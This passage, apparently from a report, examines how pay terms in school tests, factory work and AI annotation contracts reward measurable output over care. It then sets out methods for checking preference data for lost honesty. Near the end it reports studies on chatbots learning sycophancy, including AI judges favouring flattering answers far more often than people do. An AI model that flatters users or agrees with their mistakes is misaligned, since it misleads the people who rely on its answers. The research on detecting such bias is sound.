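Chicago's teachers apparently concentrated on the math that the exam was likely to include. The same seems to have happened elsewhere after the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to test students in grades 3 to 8 and judge schools by the results. A state's curriculum has many standards, which describe what students should know, and an annual exam can cover only some of them. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, found that students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger part of the state's exam in earlier years. They inferred that teachers had aimed their lessons at these predictable topics.

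Another possible reason is that exam writers return to the topics that teachers would emphasize anyway. Still, the inference fits the Chicago results, and it only requires teachers to know which topics tend to come up, not the exact questions. Annotators can similarly learn which kinds of mistakes a vendor tends to put in its gold questions, even if the vendor never reuses a question.

How much ordinary teaching suffers is less certain. Blazar and Pollard (2017) studied elementary school math in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* and found that the links between test preparation and teaching quality were weaker than critics had warned. They also doubted that more demanding tests alone would make test preparation more ambitious.

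### Students far from the pass mark

Under No Child Left Behind, a school's evaluation depended mainly on how many students passed, so an improvement counted only if it moved a student from failing to passing. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and luck on the day makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Extra teaching that adds 5 points raises the chance of passing from 42% to 62% for a student whose expected score was 58, but only from about 0.1% to 0.6% for one whose expected score was 30. A student with an expected score of 90 would almost certainly pass without it.

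Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for this pattern among fifth graders in Chicago. They worked out how third-grade scores predicted fifth-grade scores for students who took the state exam in 2001, just before it became the exam for the new law. They then predicted scores for the 2002 fifth graders, whose results did count, and compared the predictions with the actual scores. They divided students into ten groups by third-grade results, with roughly 2,000 students in each group per year.

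Students just above the middle gained most, by about 0.13 standard deviations in math and almost 0.1 in reading. The bottom two groups, whose chance of passing was less than 10%, didn't gain, and the lowest group did slightly worse in math than predicted. Results for the top group were mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern among fifth graders after Chicago's own reform. As a check, they compared fifth graders from 2004 and 2005, who all took their exams under the federal law, and didn't find the pattern.

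Sixth graders under Chicago's reform also had to reach a second, much lower score to avoid summer school. Even the weakest tenth had almost a 20% chance of reaching it in either subject. Sixth graders gained more than fifth graders at every level, and those in the third and fourth groups from the bottom gained about two months of learning. Some of this gain probably came from the students themselves, since they would lose part of their summer if they missed the score.

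Neal and Schanzenbach had no direct measure of how teachers divided their time, but they quote a newspaper report about a Maryland middle school. Staff there had to cross off the students who would never pass and those who would pass anyway. A staff member said of the rest, "Those were the kids we were supposed to focus on."

A stricter standard can therefore leave more people out, because fewer of them can reach it. A laboratory that pays a vendor only for batches above 95% accuracy gives the vendor a reason to rework a batch at 93%, but little reason to improve one at 70% or one already at 97%.

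### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

In the school studies, researchers had to use a second exam or subject as a proxy for the work teachers weren't paid for. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, measured the unpaid part of the job directly. They worked with five companies in Fujian, China, and observed 126 workers doing simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and assembling clock parts. The factories recorded how much each worker produced. They inspected at most 5% of the items for quality and didn't record who had made them, so workers could make mistakes with almost no risk.

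The researchers hired inspectors to check every item and record who had made it. The inspectors worked in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and the managers didn't tell the workers about the inspections. At one factory, a worker had to plug a circuit into a plastic shell, attach a label, fold the instructions and put everything in a box. The inspectors counted each mistake separately and divided the total by the number the worker could have made.

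Sessions usually lasted three days. On the first day, the workers did their jobs as usual. On the second, half of them got a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than normal output. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day, the two groups switched, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without the bonus. The bonus was generous, at about 40% of base pay, and the workers didn't know they were part of an experiment.

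The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the letter of encouragement, but it also raised the defect rate by an estimated 72%. The scale is clearer from the plain averages, which were 0.9 mistakes per hundred opportunities on ordinary days, 1.2 with the letter and 1.6 with the bonus. The 72% estimate comes from a logarithmic calculation that needs an adjustment for the quarter of hours in which workers made no mistakes. Hong and colleagues report reaching the same conclusion with other adjustments and without logarithms.

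Output still rose after subtracting the defects. Whether a factory should want such a bonus depends on what a defect costs.

The letter of encouragement alone raised output by about 9% over ordinary days. The effect lasted the whole day, and the researchers found no increase in defects after allowing for differences between workers. They think the workers responded because they felt management was paying attention.

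### Why it matters how the workers were already paid

Three of the companies normally paid a flat hourly wage and two paid piece rates. Among the workers on a flat wage, the bonus raised output by 29% compared with the letter and nearly doubled the defect rate. Among those already on piece rates, it raised output by less than 4%, and the researchers couldn't detect any change in defects.

Workers on piece rates already had a reason to favor speed. The theory suggests that they may have cut back on care long before the inspectors arrived, which left an extra bonus little to change. If so, the bonus's small effect on these workers would not show that piece rates protect quality. Hong and colleagues' explanation assumes that each further increase in speed is harder than the last, at a growing rate. In a simpler model where the difficulty grows steadily, a bonus would have the same effect whatever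 the worker's normal pay.

There were also probably too few workers to detect a small effect on defects. Across all workers, a 1% increase in output went with an increase of about 1.9% in the defect rate. If the same relationship held for workers on piece rates, their 4% increase in output would have raised the defect rate by only about 7%.

The companies chose their own pay systems based on their main products, and the sessions involved different tasks, so something other than pay could explain the contrast. The researchers had tried to keep the workers similar, though, by picking side jobs that needed little training. The different tasks also make it hard to tell whether workers on piece rates did lower-quality work to begin with.

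For the same reason, if a vendor adds a speed bonus for annotators who already earn a fixed sum per item and finds no drop in quality, an AI laboratory can't conclude that speed bonuses are harmless. A better test would randomly assign annotators to hourly pay or piece rates and compare the quality of their work from the start.

### When the unpaid work did not suffer

Some evidence points the other way. In *Testing High Stakes Tests*, Winters, Greene and Forster (2003) compared schools' results on high-stakes exams with their results on respected national exams that had no consequences, using data from two US states and seven school districts. In Florida, which had the country's most aggressive testing program, the correlation between the two kinds of exam was 0.96 for score levels and 0.71 for yearly gains, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They concluded that Florida's exam accurately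 measured learning and that schools' effects on it were real.

The correlation for gains is more informative, because levels depend heavily on students' backgrounds. Florida's 0.71 is good evidence that schools which improved on one exam tended to improve on the other, but it was exceptional. The average correlation for gains was 0.45, and Chicago's was practically zero (−0.02), even though its correlation for levels was 0.88.

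A correlation also doesn't reflect a change that shifts every score by the same amount. If coaching added ten points to every school's high-stakes score and nothing to the other exam, the correlation between the two exams wouldn't change. Similarly, a vendor may be able to show that annotators who do well on gold questions also do well when an expert checks their work, but that won't reveal a decline in care that they all share.

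A randomized trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman is a more serious challenge to a gloomy view of incentive pay. As Glewwe and colleagues describe it, paying teachers for higher test scores raised scores and increased exam preparation but, as in Kenya, didn't affect teachers' attendance. The Indian students also did better on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects that didn't count toward the bonus. Some of those questions were multiple choice, so better test-taking may explain part of the gain. Better math and reading may also have helped students in their other subjects, which would make the tasks complements.

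Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the design of the bonus may matter too. A prize shared by a whole school might lead teachers to do whatever raises the score with the least effort, while a stronger reward for each teacher's own results might make real teaching worthwhile. They offer this as only one possible explanation, along with differences in teachers' training and in how the two trials measured learning.

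In other studies, workers maintained quality they weren't paid for when somebody could see it. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity didn't lower quality on tasks whose quality the managers could observe. They also cite a study in which a journal paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

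Generous pay can also improve work that nobody rewards. In one study that Hong and colleagues mention, a high flat wage led data-entry workers to enter data more accurately, but not to enter more of it. In another, workers on a high piece rate improved the quality of their work, although quality didn't affect their income. Hong and colleagues are cautious about such results because some of the studies used temporary workers. That matters less for annotation, where much of the work is temporary.

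### From teachers and factory workers to annotators

The factory experiment resembles annotation more closely than the school studies do. The jobs were short and repetitive, each person worked alone, and the buyer measured quantity much better than quality. Most advertised annotation jobs also pay by the hour, as did the factories where the bonus did the most damage. The factory workers responded on the day they got the letter, whereas the Kenyan teachers needed a year to learn how their prize formula worked. A laboratory that adds a speed bonus to hourly work therefore risks a large and quick drop in care.

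An annotator paid by the hour with a strict time limit for each item may already be closer to the workers on piece rates. If so, a new bonus might do little more harm, and removing it might do little good unless the time limit also changes.

Annotators are easy to dismiss, so they probably feel more pressure to improve whatever is measured than Kenyan teachers did. Those teachers had a powerful union and were hard to fire, so a school that ignored the program lost only the chance to win a tea set or a suit. An annotator with a low agreement rate can lose all future work on a project. Chicago is a better comparison, because teachers in schools on probation reported being very worried about their jobs, and the changes there were larger and more varied. The threat of dismissal can also protect factual accuracy, but only if fact checks sometimes lead to dismissal.

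Short engagements and anonymity remove some of the reasons people have for doing good work that they aren't paid for. A teacher sees the same students every day and may meet their parents, while an annotator usually never meets the user. An annotator who expects to leave a project in three weeks also has little reason to worry about what an expert might find in three months. But many annotators are accountants, doctors or lawyers with professional standards of their own, and none of these studies shows how far they keep to those standards on an anonymous project.

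The factories couldn't tell who had made a faulty clock, but annotation software can record who judged each item and how long it took. If the vendor shares those records, the laboratory can go back to old work and examine qualities it didn't think of at the time.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to annotation. Any inspector will recognize a missing label on a box as a mistake, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's reassurance was honest. A decline in honesty could be larger or smaller than the rise in factory defects, so each buyer of annotations has to measure the effect on its own tasks.

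Secret inspection is a practical way to do that. A laboratory could have experts judge a random sample of finished comparisons without telling the annotators or their reviewers, and not use the results to set anyone's pay. If the results affected pay, annotators would eventually notice, and the laboratory would be measuring how they behave when they expect an inspection. To learn how its contract affects their work, the laboratory would also need to vary pay at random between otherwise similar groups. The researchers in Fujian could do this with the bonus but not with the basic wage.

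## Reading an annotation contract for what it rewards

A lab can predict much of the drift in its data before running any experiment by reading the terms on which annotators work. The signed contract contains only some of these terms. Time limits often appear in project guidelines, and managers may announce grounds for removal in a chat channel, so a lab that buys annotations through a vendor should ask to see the guidelines and messages as well as the contract. For each term, the lab can then compare what an annotator gets for careful work and for quick work.

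The table does this for an invented contract to compare pairs of study plans.

| Term | In this contract | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of pay | $5 per comparison | Finishing more comparisons |
| Time allowance | 10 minutes, after which the item pays nothing | Dropping any check that might run over |
| Quality score | Agreement with reviewers | Choosing the answer a reviewer will choose |
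| Grounds for removal | A score below 90% | Avoiding items on which people disagree |
| Right to skip | Allowed, but unpaid | Leaving items that take long |
| Training | Two hours, unpaid, then a test | Passing the test quickly |

### The unit of pay

At $5 per comparison, an annotator who judges only style and takes 4 minutes on each comparison finishes 15 an hour and earns $75. One who also checks the facts and takes 15 minutes finishes 4 and earns $20. The rate per comparison is the same for both, so an hour of judging only style pays almost four times as much. If the ten-minute allowance also applies, the fact-checker earns nothing.

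The annotator may also be able to choose between items. Suppose that half the items contain facts that need checking, that recognizing such an item takes one minute, and that there is no time limit. For two items, one of each kind, the choices are:

| What the annotator does | Time | Pay | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the facts where needed | 19 minutes | $10 | $32 |
| Skips the item with facts to check | 5 minutes | $5 | $60 |
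| Judges both items on style | 8 minutes | $10 | $75 |

If the only penalty for careless work is losing the $5, reviewers would have to catch and reject 73% of the style-only judgments on the items with facts before careful work paid equally well. A lower rate is enough if annotators who are caught also lose future work.

An hourly wage without a time limit pays annotators the same whether their judgments are easy or hard to verify. It also pays them the same if they do very little, which is one reason vendors add limits.

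### Time allowances

A time allowance can turn an hourly wage into a piece rate. If a vendor pays $50 an hour but only for the first five minutes of each item, an annotator can earn at most $4.17 per item. An annotator who spends fifteen minutes checking the facts in each item makes under $17 an hour.

A rater at the vendor Telus described such a rule to the Communications Workers of America. The rater might be paid for five minutes to review a YouTube video that could last three hours, and ten minutes of work would still earn only five minutes' pay.

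Some contracts are harsher. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with workers at Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and at its competitors. When time ran out on an Outlier task, workers could abandon it or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, they lost all pay for the task if they also used up the overtime. After two hours reworking a document, one American with a PhD could find only one of the two problems the software had flagged and faced getting no pay. Under a rule like this, an annotator who looks up a doubtful fact with three minutes left risks losing all pay for the task.

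Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions about pay. The company's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, described the work as a flexible way to earn extra income and said contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the past year.

Time allowances also change during a project. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the time for each of her tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said demands grew as a project went on, while the time and pay shrank. A laboratory should therefore ask what the allowance was on each date, because the first and last batches of an order may come from people working under different terms.

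Between April and July 2025, the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

Both organizations campaign for better conditions, and the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) presented the results as a concern for policymakers. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, far below the $50 median in current advertisements. Many worked for Telus and GlobalLogic, a company whose raters evaluate Google products. The survey is therefore more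 informative about routine rating than about lawyers writing rubrics.

### Quality scores and grounds for removal

A quality score can penalize annotators for taking on difficult items. Suppose an annotator agrees with reviewers on 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, where competent people often differ. If half the items are hard, the annotator scores 85% and loses the job under the invented contract. To reach 90%, the annotator has to limit hard items to a quarter of the total. Anyone reading a contract should check whether the vendor adjusts scores for difficulty and whether annotators can contest a reviewer's decision.

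A former Outlier worker told the Communications Workers of America that appeals often weren't properly reviewed because of the labor involved. Managers called it "a numbers game" and advised workers to raise their average by doing more good items. This can improve a worker's score, but it leaves the disputed item wrong if the worker was right.

Only 14% of the annotators surveyed found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Vendors had suspended 31% of all respondents at some point, usually without pay. When the rules are vague, annotators have to guess what will get them removed, and a timer on the screen is an obvious sign that speed matters.

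Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's feature, noticed that co-workers who mentioned running over time on a hard task could be gone from the Slack channel the next day. He began switching off the tracking software while he read instructions so that he would look faster. When a task took too long, he stopped the clock and finished it for free.

Inaccurate time records can therefore make the problem worse. If a task takes 50 minutes and the annotator records 35, a vendor that uses the records to set the next allowance will think there is time to spare. A laboratory that treats recorded time as a sign of care will also underestimate how much work went into the item. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and stop workers from using AI.

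### The right to skip

Letting annotators skip items can improve the data if they skip what they cannot judge. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) presents a mathematical model in which workers skip questions they don't expect to answer reliably, and software weights each person's answers according to how many questions that person skipped. In the model, the group classifies objects more accurately than if everyone has to answer everything. The paper also considers "greedy" workers who answer every question, as a piece rate encourages people to do. One remedy it considers is to discard their answers.

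In the model, the questions are about equally difficult and people skip because they are unsure. Under the $5 contract, an annotator may know how to check a syllabus but skip it because checking takes too long. If the vendor records why each item was skipped and who eventually handled it, the laboratory has some chance of telling the two kinds of skip apart.

In late 2024, Google restricted when people rating answers by its chatbot Gemini could skip a prompt. Google had previously told them to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or math. According to Android Authority, which relayed reporting by TechCrunch, the new rules barred GlobalLogic's raters from skipping prompts that needed specialized knowledge and instructed them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand." Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*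 gave the example of a doctor facing a question about law.

Such a doctor can still judge whether a legal answer is polite and well organized. Under the old rule, a doctor who didn't know the law left the rating blank for someone else to fill in. The new rule can lead the doctor to submit a rating based mostly on style, and the laboratory may not notice unless it also asks raters to note which parts they understood.

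Google has played down the influence of its raters. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that a Google spokesperson, responding to a 2025 investigation by The Guardian, said ratings help measure how well the company's systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." Even if the ratings are used only for measurement, inaccurate ones could mislead developers. GlobalLogic declined to comment for a 2025 article in The Nation about its raters, who had published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security.

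### Unpaid training

Unpaid preparation lowers an annotator's real wage and discourages them from preparing thoroughly. John, an Outlier worker in Brighton whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months. His starting wage of $15 an hour drops to $11.25 when the training hours are included. Older research described by TIME found that 250 workers on five platforms spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests. At that proportion, an advertised $50 an hour would be worth less than $37.

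An annotator who isn't paid to learn the guidelines has good reason to learn only what the entrance test covers. Rereading them earns the annotator nothing, and the project may never start. In the Communications Workers of America's survey, 56% of independent contractors said they received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. More than half of all respondents said they weren't paid for qualification tests.

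In the survey, 87% of respondents also said they at least sometimes (once a month or more) get tasks for which they lack adequate training, and 46% said this happens several times a week or more. The report's summary says the 87% get such tasks "regularly", which is too strong because the figure includes people who answered only "sometimes". A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having to reach 97% accuracy with documents that didn't cover the range of answers raters saw each day.

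When a laboratory revises its guidelines halfway through a project, it should check whether annotators are paid to read the new version. An AI fact-checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions in quick succession. If the reading is unpaid, some annotators will probably keep applying the old rules.

### Four routes of drift

Annotators under such terms can give less attention to hard qualities within an item, avoid hard items, write easy prompts when they choose the topic, or guess what a reviewer or the majority will say. The evidence for these behaviors differs a great deal.

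Most of the direct evidence that hurried annotators give each item less attention is testimony. One worker in the union's survey checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task and her speed closely monitored. A rater in The Guardian's investigation, as Tangermann relays it, felt pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These accounts show that workers thought they had too little time, but not how many errors they missed. The Chinese factory experiment did measure a rise in defects when workers had a reason to hurry, but in packing and assembly rather than annotation.

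Sometimes the buyer's instructions ask for less careful work. In 2023, Bloomberg obtained Google's instructions for rating Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that raters sometimes had as little as three minutes. Google expected them to grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in the training documents was about the dose of a blood pressure drug. Raters who didn't look up the dose in a medical reference were following instructions. When judging old data, it therefore helps to read the guidelines of the time before blaming the annotators.

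**Skipping and abandoning hard items.** In the union's survey, more than 60% said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least once in a while because the allotted time was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. These figures are self-reported, and passing a task to someone more qualified can be the right decision.

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 681 online workers started a demanding job, judging the truthfulness of statements on several scales. Of these, 29% finished, 52% quit and 18% failed the quality checks too often. Most workers who commented at the end said they had enjoyed the task, but those who had already quit could not comment there.

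*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an even higher dropout rate for a similar job. Of 2,742 workers, 75% left and 11% finished. Abandonment was 18% higher than in an earlier version with fewer questions. The paper suggests the increase came from the extra work of two more questionnaires and one more scale. That is plausible, but the two versions ran as separate tasks, so other differences could have contributed.

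Nearly everyone who left did so after the first statement. They were turning down the whole job, so the figures don't show whether annotators skip the hard items within a job. The figures do show that the people who finish a demanding task can be a small and possibly unusual fraction of those who start it. A laboratory should ask how many annotators opened each item without finishing it, and compare the numbers across topics.

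**Writing easy prompts.** The pay terms give annotators a reason to do this, but the evidence that they do is mostly indirect. If a vendor pays the same for any prompt and lets annotators choose the topic, they earn as much for requesting a pancake recipe as for asking about inheritance tax, and the recipe takes far less effort to judge. The data will then contain many recipes, perhaps all judged very well. Comparing the topic counts with what real users ask would reveal this.

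Requiring prompts that the model fails on makes easy topics less attractive but encourages other shortcuts. When the retail specialist's time fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot make it sound more human. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman confirmed the company had caught some contractors using AI. Neither account shows how widespread the practice is.

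An Outlier worker described a project with two-hour slots in which people earned nothing unless they got the model to fail. A contract like that rewards the first failure an annotator can find, however trivial. Bounties for red teaming can do the same.

**Guessing what others will say.** The evidence here is also testimony about pressure to conform. A business expert who worked for Outlier told the union's researchers that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response, which led to an appeal. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a rater who had to explain each score on a scale of 1 to 5 recalls that the project manager wanted explanations copied word for word from the scoring guidelines. A laboratory reading those explanations would learn which guideline the rater cited, but very little about how the rater reached the score.

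Vendors may also remove people for disagreeing. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes an earlier method that filters out workers who repeatedly disagree with others. This can remove people who click at random, but also the one annotator who checks the facts. None of this establishes how often annotators give the expected answer against their own judgment. To find out, a laboratory could ask a randomly chosen group of annotators for their own judgment and, separately, for a prediction of the majority's, with no penalty if the two differ.

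### When laboratories prefer work they can check

The same pull affects laboratories when they decide what to order. Research teams also have measured results, such as scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Math and programming tasks are attractive because software can often check the results.

Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, by a writer who trains language models on mathematical and logical problems, links annotators' wages to this demand. The writer argues that vendors can advertise $50 an hour because laboratories will pay more than 100 times as much, or over $5,000, to raise their scores on reasoning benchmarks by a few percentage points. This is one insider's estimate, but it suggests how much a small measurable improvement can be worth to a buyer.

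A laboratory often has good reason to order such tasks. A correct proof or a working program is valuable, and checking it by computer leaves less room for careless annotation. Drift occurs if these orders take money and staff away from other qualities the laboratory needs, such as honest advice, because progress on those is harder to demonstrate.

Laboratories have spent billions on rubrics, which suggests they buy more than what a computer can check. But even in a rubric, a laboratory may prefer criteria that graders readily agree on. For the study plan, "has sixteen rows" is a more convenient criterion than "would still seem like good advice after the exam."

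Hiring experts doesn't prevent this. A biologist with a PhD told the union's researchers that a project had recruited specialists but, except for one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A journalist recruited by Meta told the Reuters Institute that he checked AI-generated videos and prompts for clarity, visual errors and inappropriate content, and felt he wasn't using his journalism skills at all.

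A laboratory can look for drift in its own orders by sorting its spending into tasks with an automatic check, tasks with a rubric and tasks that need open-ended judgment, then comparing the shares with what it wants the model to do well. It should also check what its contract with the vendor rewards, as it would with the annotators' terms. A worker on Google projects recalled a manager warning raters to get their times down because the company hadn't yet secured the project. A vendor chosen for its speed has a reason to impose tight time limits even if the laboratory never asks for them.

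## Testing whether preference data has lost honesty

A laboratory can learn from a contract where annotators have reason to save effort, but it has to examine the data to find out whether they did. A single choice can't show whether honesty mattered to the annotator, but the laboratory can estimate how much it did from many choices, if someone else has worked out which answers were honest.

### Parts of honesty that an expert can check

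Honesty is too broad a label for experts to apply consistently, because an answer can be honest in one respect and not in another. Splitting the label into five parts helps.

| Part | What the expert checks | How a study plan could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether the statements are true | It gives the wrong exam date |
| Faithfulness to the source | Whether the answer represents a supplied text correctly | The student pastes in the syllabus, and the plan includes a topic that isn't there |
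| Confidence that matches the evidence | Whether the wording is as certain as the evidence allows | It promises a pass in an exam that half the candidates fail |
| Admission of ignorance | Whether the answer says so when information is missing | It makes up this year's pass rate |
| Disagreement with a mistaken user | Whether the answer corrects the user's errors | The student says four hours a week is plenty, and the plan agrees |

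Honesty depends on what a speaker believes, so an honest person can be wrong. Experts who read a chatbot's answer can't see what the chatbot believes, if it believes anything, so they check whether the answer says what an honest, well-informed adviser would have written. This check doesn't measure whether the advice helped the student months later.

Accuracy and confidence need separate labels. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes how a good judge would rank four kinds of answer, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. If experts only mark answers as right or wrong, the laboratory can't tell whether annotators penalized false certainty.

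Agreeing with a user who is right isn't dishonest, so agreement also needs two labels, one for the user's claim and one for the response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so someone has to judge the claim first.

### Comparing what annotators rewarded with what the buyer wanted

The laboratory starts with a random sample of finished comparisons. If the terms changed during the project, it should sample each period separately. The sample needs enough pairs whose answers differ in the quality of interest. If 20% of pairs have a factual error in only one answer, a sample of 1,000 pairs has about 200 informative ones, enough to estimate how often annotators chose the accurate answer to within about 7 percentage points.

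Experts label every answer for each part of honesty, taking as much time as they need and without seeing which answer the annotator chose. The lab also records easily visible features such as length, formatting and a confident tone. A second expert should label some of the same answers, because a low weight means little if experts can't agree on what counts as a failure. If each pair takes an expert an hour at $150, 1,000 pairs cost $150,000, which is expensive for a test but far cheaper than even a quick fact check of all 100,000 comparisons in the earlier example.

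The next step is a regression, which estimates how much each quality counted in the annotators' choices. The formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modeling, with labels in place of the reward model's scores:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b1d1 + b2d2 + …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one label, and each b is the weight of that label.

Suppose the buyer wants a factually accurate answer to beat an otherwise similar answer with an error 90% of the time, and a tidy answer to beat an untidy one 60% of the time. These win rates correspond to weights of 2.2 for accuracy and 0.4 for tidiness. But the weights estimated by the regression are 0.4 for accuracy and 1.1 for tidiness, which correspond to win rates of 60% and 75%. An accurate but untidy answer would beat a tidy but wrong one 86% of the time under the buyer's weights, but only 33% of the time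 under the estimated weights.

Few buyers have such numbers in mind, so a practical substitute is to have the experts choose the better answer in each pair, using the same guidelines as the annotators, and then run the same regression on the experts' choices.

The ratio between weights helps distinguish drift from carelessness, because drift changes which weight is larger. If half the choices in the example were random and the other half were what the buyer wanted, the accurate answer would win 70% of the time and the tidy one 55%. Both weights would shrink, but accuracy would still count for much more than tidiness.

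A feature's weight also depends on what else is in the regression. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that voters on its website, where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, slightly favored answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 votes from the same site and included the variety of the cited sources and the amount of unique content in the regression. With these held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a one-standard-deviation increase in variety made it 1.8 points more likely to win. Hou and colleagues also controlled for question type and for which AI model wrote each answer. Without the control for the model, a good model's harmless habits could look like the reason people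 prefer it.

A laboratory can test whether a feature causes people to choose an answer by editing answers so that they differ mainly in that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having an AI model rewrite answers to be, for example, more flattering, vague or wordy. The same method works for honesty if an expert inserts one false statement into a correct answer.

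### A worked case from 2023

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, carried out an early version of this test. They collected answers from four AI models, along with texts written by people, for three tasks: summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions and explaining how to do things. One group of online workers checked 900 of these texts for ten types of error:

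- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims or offers beyond a chatbot's role
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of material in the request, which Hosking and colleagues call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using "whatever criteria you think are important." Hosking and colleagues then regressed the scores on the errors using Lasso, a method that sets negligible weights to zero. Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentation lowered it much less. The four error types with no weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content.

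The workers who looked for errors agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Factual errors also take much more work to verify.

To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different request. The annotators rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, although its facts were no worse than usual. Apparently, when an answer seemed bad in one way, annotators blamed it for other faults too.

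In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the AI models write more cautiously or more assertively. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves and compared their results with the crowd's. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Misrepresentation, crowd | Misrepresentation, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
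| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the experts found the most. It flagged errors in those answers at less than a tenth of the experts' rate, even though the workers had a list of errors and were told to use Wikipedia or Google. Attention checks alone would have given a vendor no reason to doubt these workers.

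The experts checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between their rates for cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance. They were also the study's own authors. The crowd figures may be too low because the study used the most common of several people's labels, so an error that only one person noticed could be lost. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for assertive answers.

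The missed errors also make the first experiment harder to interpret, because its regression relied on the crowd's labels. If those labels missed most factual errors, the regression would underestimate how much people penalized the errors they did notice, which is the main reason to use expert labels. Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall scores (0.68), though people may also have judged good answers to be more assertive.

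The error rates describe models from 2023 and say little about current chatbots.

### Agreement with users who are wrong

Researchers have often suspected that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested this on three human preference datasets. They used an AI grader to decide whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items.

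The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
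| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF shows the strongest preference for agreement across all claims, but much of that preference comes from cases where the user had a point, and it is small for invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is largest for invalid moral claims. A laboratory that measured only overall agreement would have wrongly judged HH-RLHF the most worrying dataset.

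Even justified agreement can cause problems later. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many examples in which the user was right may learn that agreeing is good in general.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also found little sign that people prefer flattery itself. For 100 questions that included an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy, they compared a plain answer with one that praised and agreed with the user. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. AI judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time, so a laboratory that replaces annotators with AI judges to save money could make sycophancy worse.

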